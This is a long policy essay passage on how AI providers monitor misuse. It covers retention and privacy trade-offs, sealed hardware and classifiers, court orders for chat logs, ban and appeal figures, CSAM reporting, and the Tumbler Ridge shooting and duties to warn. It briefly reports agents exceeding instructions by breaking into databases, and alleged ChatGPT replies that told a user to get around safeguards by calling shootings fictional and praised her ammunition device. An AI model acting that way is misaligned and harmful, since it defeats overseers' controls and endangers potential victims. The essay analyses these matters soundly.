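Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's cloud account. It also looks for agents that exceed their instructions, such as by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the software packages a suspected threat as a "Safety Case", which contains no requests or answers, and that the customer's security team can load this into its usual alert software. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's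 platform, the cloud company runs the checks.

Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objects that moving a mandatory copy is not the same as eliminating it. I think this objection is right but incomplete.

A thief who breaks into the customer's cloud, or a court that orders the customer to hand over its records, can now get a month of conversations that wouldn't have been kept under ordinary zero data retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that promising that employees can't see the data is weaker than promising that the company's systems can't, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it.

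Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns customers' security teams that they now also have to staff the queue of alerts. A large bank already has people cleared to read its confidential material, and they can judge an alert better than an outsider could, but a small clinic may have nobody to review alerts.

The arrangement works best when the culprit is a thief with a stolen key or one bad employee. If the customer is a front for criminals, an alert sent only to the customer warns the culprits. OpenAI's copy of the alert's category and severity gives it some basis for cutting off such an account, but not for checking whether the alert was right. Separate stores also make it harder to link the activity of an attacker who uses keys stolen from forty companies, because each company holds only its own part of the evidence.

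### Who may read a stored conversation

Where the provider does hold the text, it limits who reads it by restricting access to certain roles, requiring approval for each case, recording every access, and hiding the user's identity from the reader. Microsoft's manager approvals and Anthropic's tamper-proof access log, described earlier, are examples of these controls.

An access log deters snooping only if somebody checks it. Anthropic lets eligible organisations receive logs of access to their data, so they can notice access they didn't expect. Consumers get nothing comparable. Anthropic gives an automated flag as one example of what can lead to human review, so there may be other grounds.

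Hiding the user's name is the weakest of these controls, because conversations often contain details that identify the user. Press reports in 2026 gave examples of this, although they involved reviewers who were working to improve a product, not looking for misuse.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by 404 Media on September 14, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some in full. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors rated the chatbot's replies and helped train it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They did not see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

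Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. For Ruth Okafor, the island vet, the summary could include the facts that identify her. The filter in use was Privacy Filter, which often misses personal details when nothing nearby marks them as personal.

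404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers for users who switch the setting on, and said it removes account identifiers. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. A year earlier, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported that contractors reviewing Meta's chatbots saw personal details, including users' real names.

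### When a court wants the logs

Once a company stores conversations, people can also ask for them for reasons unrelated to safety. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and it wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced its journalism.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute.

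OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In an update that October, the company said the Times was still demanding that it keep some user data from April to September 2025. The hold no longer covered conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

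The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant, leaving fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations, and proposed to search the sample and produce only those. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users have a privacy interest, but reasoned that they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that removing identifiers, together with the court's confidentiality order, protected them sufficiently.

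If the software that removes identifiers from the 20 million conversations missed something in only one in 1,000, 20,000 conversations would still contain identifying information. The confidentiality order matters more than redaction because it limits who reads the text and what they may do with it. Authors Alliance, a writers' organisation, reported in November 2026 that the combined lawsuits were still pending.

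The case strengthens the argument for short retention, since a court can't order a company to produce text that no longer exists. It also leaves unclear whether a party suing the AI company could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed that question when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared.

### Processing in sealed hardware

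Ordinary encryption protects a conversation on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks. It doesn't protect the conversation while the model processes it, because the text must be decrypted first. An administrator of the machine could then, in principle, copy the text from memory.

Sealed hardware is meant to keep administrators from accessing the data a server is processing. In the common version, called confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and it blocks access even by the machine's own operating system. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, instead seals the whole server, using Apple's own chips, which start only software that Apple has signed.

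The user's device needs proof that it is dealing with such a machine. The process that supplies it is called attestation, and in Apple's system it works roughly as follows:

1. When a server starts, its security hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs this fingerprint together with the server's public encryption key.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public list of released software, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't remove them unnoticed.
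4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts its request with the server's key, so that only a server it has checked can decrypt it.
5. The server answers and discards the request.

Apple can't inspect the conversations afterwards because the servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. Only specified technical measurements may leave the servers. An outside company relays the requests and hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard to single out one user.

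Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips inside protected environments, and the user's device checks an attestation before sending anything. NCC Group, a security firm that examined the system for Google, found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal.

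Attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is safe. Somebody still has to read the code, and Apple publishes its server software and offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. The hardware's protection can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from sealed environments on Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the operator has, even though the seal is supposed to exclude the operator.

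The privacy that such a system gives users also hinders misuse monitoring. If the poisoner uses it to ask about his father's heart drug, there is no log to search and no account history showing what he asked before.

### A sealed classifier that releases only a verdict

One proposal is to put the misuse classifier inside the sealed system too, where it would read everything and send the provider only a verdict. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong guardrails without making human access routine. Tetali also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

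The gain in privacy is large. If a verdict consists of one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, it has 32 possible values and reveals at most five bits of information (log₂ 32 = 5) beyond its timing and the account it concerns. Those five bits can still harm someone, because a verdict of "self-harm, severe" next to a named account is sensitive health information, even if it is wrong.

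Checking the classifier is harder, because attestation can show that every user gets the same classifier but not what it looks for. If the provider published the model, outsiders could test it, but attackers could also practise on it until they found wording it misses. An independent auditor could instead test the classifier in confidence and sign its fingerprint, and users' software could refuse any version without that signature. This would also make it harder for a government to secretly add a category such as political dissent. But each update would have to wait for the auditor, and new jailbreaks can require a fix within days.

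An auditor could measure recall by sending in invented conversations. But nobody could read a random sample of real, unflagged conversations, so the provider would have no direct way to discover kinds of misuse the auditor hadn't thought of.

No one could read the flagged conversations to weed out mistakes, either. In the earlier example with 10 million conversations a day, almost all the users a provider banned on such verdicts would be innocent. For 99% of the verdicts to be right at that base rate and 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million harmless conversations. A verdict from a realistic classifier can justify a mild response, such as switching the user to a weaker model or requiring an identity check, but not a ban.

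An appeal would require someone to see the text. OpenAI's business customers can look at their own records and share them with the company to contest a decision. A consumer service could copy this. The sealed system would hash the flagged conversation together with a random number, send the hash to the provider, and give the text and the number to the user. If the user appealed, the provider could recompute the hash to confirm that the user hadn't edited the text. To clear herself, the nurse who asked about a lethal dose would have to show someone at the provider a conversation that might include her patient's medical history.

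### European rules on keeping and deleting

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes, use no more than those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It permits monitoring for misuse if the company has a legal basis, often its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of users. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a provider that keeps logs for 30 days has to be able to explain why seven wouldn't be enough. That is hard without figures showing how much more misuse the longer period helps detect.

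The purpose rule affects the use of contractors. A company that stores a chat to detect crime can't simply reuse it to improve a product. It needs a compatible purpose or a separate legal basis, and it must inform people of who will receive their data. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty to inform applies when the data is collected. The duty doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify the person, so hiding usernames from contractors would not remove it. No court is reported to have applied the judgment to Project Lily so far. It interpreted the parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the relevant wording closely matches the GDPR's.

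The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can demand that a human reconsider it. A chatbot ban may not always be serious enough to qualify. If a ban took away someone's livelihood, the provider would struggle to defend using a sealed classifier whose decisions nobody can check.

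The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Suppliers must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and report serious incidents.

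These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Most general chatbots are not high-risk, and the clinic's appointment assistant probably isn't either, though software that ranked emergency patients would be. The Act requires records of events that help to identify risks, which need not include the full text of every conversation. A company could log that a guardrail was triggered, with the time and the model version, and delete the conversation text.

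The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. A postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025. They must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no period for which they must store users' conversations.

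### Whether the law should require monitoring

In the United States, providers mostly monitor by choice. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications but makes exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protection of the provider's own rights. These exceptions allow a company to look for misuse but do not require it to.

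The case for a mandate starts with the fact that a banned user can move to another provider, which doesn't know what the first one suspected. A law that only required companies to report what they found would help, but it might encourage some to stop looking. De Mello Barreto therefore considers mandatory records on the model of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes US banks record customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, partly because the government needed legal process to get the records and the duties covered specific kinds of transaction.

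Conversations are more intimate than bank transfers, and US courts have become more protective of digital records since 1974. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches to the location data that phone companies hold. It considered how revealing the data was, how much it covered, and whether people could avoid producing it. De Mello Barreto thinks AI conversations raise all three concerns, though the last one least, because people choose to type their questions. A duty to monitor everyone could therefore be unconstitutional.

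Companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but the law doesn't make them search for it, which is partly why appeals courts have upheld the reporting requirement. A law that ordered AI providers to scan every conversation would lose that defence, because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as its agent.

To meet these objections, de Mello Barreto suggests limiting automated scans to predefined signs of catastrophic harm, such as attempts to build biological weapons. The law could forbid companies to pass on unflagged conversations in bulk, require deletion after a set time, and bar the police from using the data for lesser crimes. An independent board could watch for gradual expansion, and users could sue over improper access. De Mello Barreto argues that such clear rules might protect privacy better than the present system, in which companies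 decide how far to cooperate with the authorities.

Civil-liberties objections remain even with those limits. Every conversation would pass through a scanner ordered by the state, and people with innocent questions about illness, drugs or politics might stop asking them. Legislators could later widen the list of harms, which would be easier than creating the system. Because misuse is rare, false alarms would also overwhelm the authorities. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's financial-crimes agency. If the provider in the running example had to report every flag, it would file about 37 million reports a year by itself, nearly all of them about harmless conversations.

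A mandate to keep records would also restrict the privacy techniques described above, and could rule out zero data retention and sealed systems that leave no log, at least for the models it covered. A determined attacker could still download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no provider keeps a record. The people who stayed with the monitored services would include careless criminals, some of them dangerous, and nearly all the law-abiding people who have private matters they wouldn't want a stranger to read.

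## What happens after a flag: warnings, bans and reports to the police

Once a classifier flags a conversation, the provider can do anything from declining one request to giving the user's name to the police. Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare, so the harsher steps need evidence that a classifier can't supply. The standards in this table are suggestions based on how much harm a mistake would do, and no company has published them as its rules.

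| Step | Evidence that should be enough | What a mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request or use a weaker model | One high classifier score | One answer |
| Warn | Several flagged requests of the same kind | Worry, and perhaps silence on the subject |
| Limit features or pause the account | A pattern over several conversations | Days of lost work |
| Send to human review | A flag that a second, different check confirms | A stranger reads private text |
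| Suspend during an investigation | A reviewer finds a probable serious breach | Weeks without the service or saved work |
| Ban | A reviewer finds a clear breach in context | Permanent loss of the account, perhaps of a livelihood |
| Tell other companies | A confirmed breach, with technical evidence of who is behind it | Suspicion on services the user never misused |
| Refer to the police | Signs of real danger to somebody, which a specialist has also assessed | A police visit, an arrest or a record |

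A case can skip steps. If someone describes a plan to kill a named person, a reviewer should read the conversation at once, because a warning might only prompt the user to open another account. Human review is harder to contest than a ban, since the user may never learn that it happened.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a breach of the rules. If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and may close the user's other accounts. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an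 imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced milder measures. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats are ended this way. A crime novelist flagged by mistake would lose access for a few days instead of losing the account. Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 will also get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. Because OpenAI estimates users' ages, this limit will affect some adults too.

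Sometimes a provider can alert someone other than the police. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, and it may notify them if its software and reviewers detect acute distress. The parents get only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, not the conversation. A parent may be more help than a police officer, unless the parent is causing the distress.

Enforcement also costs the provider money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position has a financial reason to delay bans, which makes published enforcement figures more important.

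### Bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals for each half-year. The 2025 figures below come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026). The 2026 figures come from *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 about the company's July update.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
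| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may have risen much less. Anthropic's enforcement also covers breaches of its terms of service and of its rules about which countries it serves. A single fraudulent network can include thousands of accounts, so a few large operations could explain much of the increase.

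The share of successful appeals more than tripled. Either the newer bans were less accurate or Anthropic became more willing to reverse them, and the totals can't show which. By the company's own judgement, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.4% of the total. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal each ban. But 42,000 is likely an undercount, because some innocent people don't appeal and a company reviewing its own decisions may reject valid appeals.

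OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, counts 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. It gives no totals for bans, appeals or the company's own referrals to the police, though it links to separate reports for the European Union.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day, according to a figure released on October 30 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company didn't say which countries received them, how many concerned threats to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals are rising.

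OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing police referrals by country or the number of bans. Anthropic's page for late 2025 counts bans and legal requests, but not cases in which the company itself approached the police about a violent user. To judge a referral policy, outsiders would need to know how many cases the company investigated, how many it referred, and in how many the police found a real threat.

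### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs separate treatment because the user's intent matters less. A stored image can be illegal whatever the user planned to do with it, and software can recognise many known images without interpreting the surrounding conversation.

The software matches images by comparing fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, because an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records which square is brighter in each pair of neighbours in a row. Each of the eight rows has eight pairs, so the fingerprint is 64 ones and zeros. The software reports a match if, say, no more than five of them differ from the fingerprint of a known image.

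If the ones and zeros were random, an unrelated picture would come that close to a given fingerprint about once in two trillion comparisons. Real pictures resemble each other more than random digits do, so false matches are more common than that. A match is still much stronger evidence than a classifier's score for a sentence. Matching also protects privacy fairly well, because it reveals only whether a picture resembles one on the list.

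To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI compares uploads with images its staff have flagged and with a vetted library from Thorn, which builds child-protection tools. It also uses a Thorn classifier to look for new material. Its child-safety team reports every instance it identifies, including requests for such material, and immediately bans the account.

New images and written requests have no known fingerprint to match, so flags on them are less certain. A classifier could, for example, flag a parent who uploads a photograph of a toddler's rash. Because a flag can lead to a ban and a report, a trained person should examine anything that only a classifier has found.

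Reports of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house. According to OpenAI, a report may contain the illegal material and information about both the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to the police. US law requires providers to report apparent CSAM once they know of it, whether or not a child seems to be in immediate danger, and to preserve the reported material for a year. Providers therefore have much less discretion than with threats of violence.

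The number of child exploitation reports OpenAI sends has grown quickly. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives totals of 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The company sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026. One user or one image can lead to several reports, so these totals don't show the number of offenders. Briefly adds that Google publishes its own total without saying what share relates to AI.

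Anthropic reported 613 items to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period it described matching known images, and for the second it also mentioned classifiers, so some of the increase may come from better detection rather than a change in what users did. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, the company released another detection tool in November 2026 and offered help to investigators.

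### The Tumbler Ridge case

Companies have far more discretion in how they handle threats of violence. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Her conversations had involved gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

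Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account that month without telling the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI didn't connect to her.

On February 10, 2026, at 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

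Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" based on what it could see in June 2025. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time in a conversation. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the same account.

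O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep improving its referral rules with the Canadian government, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, and get better at recognising people it had banned. The company would also periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. In the spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

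OpenAI may have missed another chance to alert the police. In her letter, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting, but she did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If staff had rechecked the previous year's bans for violence, they might have referred Van Rootselaar before February. This check would have covered only accounts that people had already read and found in breach of the rules.

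### Which stage failed

Detection worked on the first account. The software flagged it about eight months before the attack, and people read the flagged material. OpenAI hasn't said whether the software also flagged the second account, so it isn't clear how well detection worked after the ban.

The reviewers saw enough to justify a ban, but whether they also saw grounds for telling the police is disputed. OpenAI maintains that the evidence fell short of its test for a referral. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the review team advised telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. Bot Mutiny traces this claim, which no court has tested, to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If the claim is true, the reviewers recognised the danger and their superiors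 overruled them, but if OpenAI's version is right, the staff applied a rule that was too narrow for this case.

In both versions, the process failed at referral. The requirement that a threat be "imminent" made that likely. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so a person can move towards violence for months without meeting that requirement.

OpenAI had a system for spotting banned people who open new accounts, but O'Leary acknowledged that it failed to detect this user's return. The ban may have made her harder to monitor, since it closed the account that staff knew about. Linking accounts through payment details or devices, as described earlier, works less well against one person than against a large fraudulent network, because a network leaves many more traces.

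ChatGPT's safeguards may also have failed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two reports from the magazine Mother Jones. One alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The other, which relies on unnamed sources, alleges that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later suggested improvements. If these reports are accurate, the safeguards had faults that a better referral policy would not have fixed.

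Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited, found weapons and got her help, or they might have spoken to her once and closed the file. British Columbia argues that one call could have prevented the attack, which is possible, but the flag alone doesn't prove it.

### The lawsuits and the chat logs

*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students who were at the school filed 30 lawsuits in September 2026, adding to seven that victims' families had already filed in California. The survivors allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan.

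British Columbia sued OpenAI for negligence on September 21. It wants damages for costs such as mental health care and a new school, and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the claims involve local policing, firearms rules and mental health treatment. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general at the time, answered that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

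OpenAI is in a separate dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner. La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that the commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and about ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar, but the company didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. In October the office announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation is mainly about how ChatGPT uses personal data in its answers, including whether those answers might influence behaviour.

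On December 3, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of the chat logs should become public, and set the release for December 8. Parts about making explosives and other weapons will stay out of that release while the parties negotiate a narrow sealing proposal. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act as reasons for secrecy. Corley found that the company hadn't given specific, compelling reasons. Neither the province nor the police had asked for secrecy, and much of the material had already appeared in the press.

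The ruling means that text a company keeps because of a flag can later become a public court record. That text may describe relatives, classmates or others who never used the service. The ruling doesn't make ordinary people's chats public, since it concerns a dead user and a case of obvious public interest.

### Duties to warn

US and Canadian laws have long allowed companies to warn the authorities in an emergency but generally haven't required them to. The US Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give the government a user's messages if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, it wouldn't prevent OpenAI from warning the authorities.

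Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. This notice is useful because people can't correct a mistaken report they don't know about.

California adopted two narrower duties in 2025. One law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to a crisis service, but it doesn't require the companies to call the police. The other requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These are events such as a developer losing control of a model or a model contributing to a catastrophe, so one user's plan for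 a shooting would not normally count.

A court could also create a duty without new legislation. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

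The comparison with therapists partly supports a duty to report for AI companies. Like a therapist, OpenAI may learn of a danger that nobody else knows about. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge risk and often knows who the victim would be, while a reviewer at an AI company has a piece of text from a stranger, who may be writing a novel. A workable duty would therefore apply only after staff had read the text and found a serious risk. A duty to report every flag would cause the many false alarms described in the previous section.

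The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may show whether negligence law already requires AI companies to report possible shooters. The court order that British Columbia wants would bind only OpenAI, and O'Leary's promises to Canada are voluntary. A general duty of this kind would intrude much more on ordinary conversations than the scans for catastrophic harm that de Mello Barreto proposes.

### Whether to refer more people to the police

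The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the company doesn't. They may have had a call from a worried teacher, or know there are guns in the house. A conversation that leaves OpenAI's reviewers unsure could be decisive for an officer with that information. The company doesn't have to prove someone is dangerous before asking the police to check.

The potential benefit is also very large. Suppose a provider's specialists examine 2,000 worrying accounts in a year, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, they report 200 accounts to the police, including five of the attackers. Under a looser rule, they report 1,000, including eight. The looser rule adds 800 reports, three about attackers and 797 about people who would have hurt nobody. If the police stop one in three of the attackers reported to them, the looser rule prevents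 one more attack.

Many people would accept 797 needless visits to prevent a school shooting if each visit were a calm conversation at the door. The trade-off is worse if officers treat the report as proof, or arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. It says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, but hasn't said how often.

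One case OpenAI cites shows how hard it is to judge the results of reports to the police. As Rijo recounts, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

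The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is correct, but if it is wrong, a man lost almost two months of freedom because of what he typed to a chatbot. The chatbot's missing replies could show whether he was describing a plan or taking part in a fiction that the chatbot encouraged, so a provider that refers someone to the police should include both sides of the relevant exchange.

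The case also crossed a border. A report about a Canadian teenager goes to police who answer to Canadian courts, but some other governments imprison people for their politics or sexuality. A lower threshold for reporting violence would be dangerous in a country where officials describe protest as violence. OpenAI hasn't said which countries' police receive its referrals.

Reports to the police could harm people in distress even where the police are good. Some new mothers have unwanted thoughts of harming their babies, a known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and are horrified by them. A woman who describes such thoughts to a chatbot needs reassurance and medical help, and a police visit could keep her from ever mentioning them again. If users come to expect such visits, many will stop confiding in the chatbot. It then can't direct them to help, and the provider loses the warning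 signs it wanted. Someone could also type threats on an enemy's unlocked laptop to get the police sent to that person's home.

TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But a person can be a danger to both themselves and others, as in Tumbler Ridge, so a rule that separates the two still depends on a reviewer's judgement.

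The evidence supports a lower threshold for reporting users to the police if staff have already banned them for violence. Reviewers have already read these users' conversations, so a second assessment by a specialist adds little intrusion, and the first reviewer's decision has excluded most innocent people. A credible risk of serious violence should be enough to justify a report, even if no attack seems imminent. The police should get the relevant exchange and the reviewers' doubts about it, but not the user's whole history.

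Lowering the threshold for reporting unreviewed flags to the police would be much harder to defend. Most of the people reported would be harmless, including many whose conversations no specialist had assessed. It also wouldn't have been necessary in Van Rootselaar's case, since OpenAI's staff had read her conversations and closed her account eight months before the shooting.
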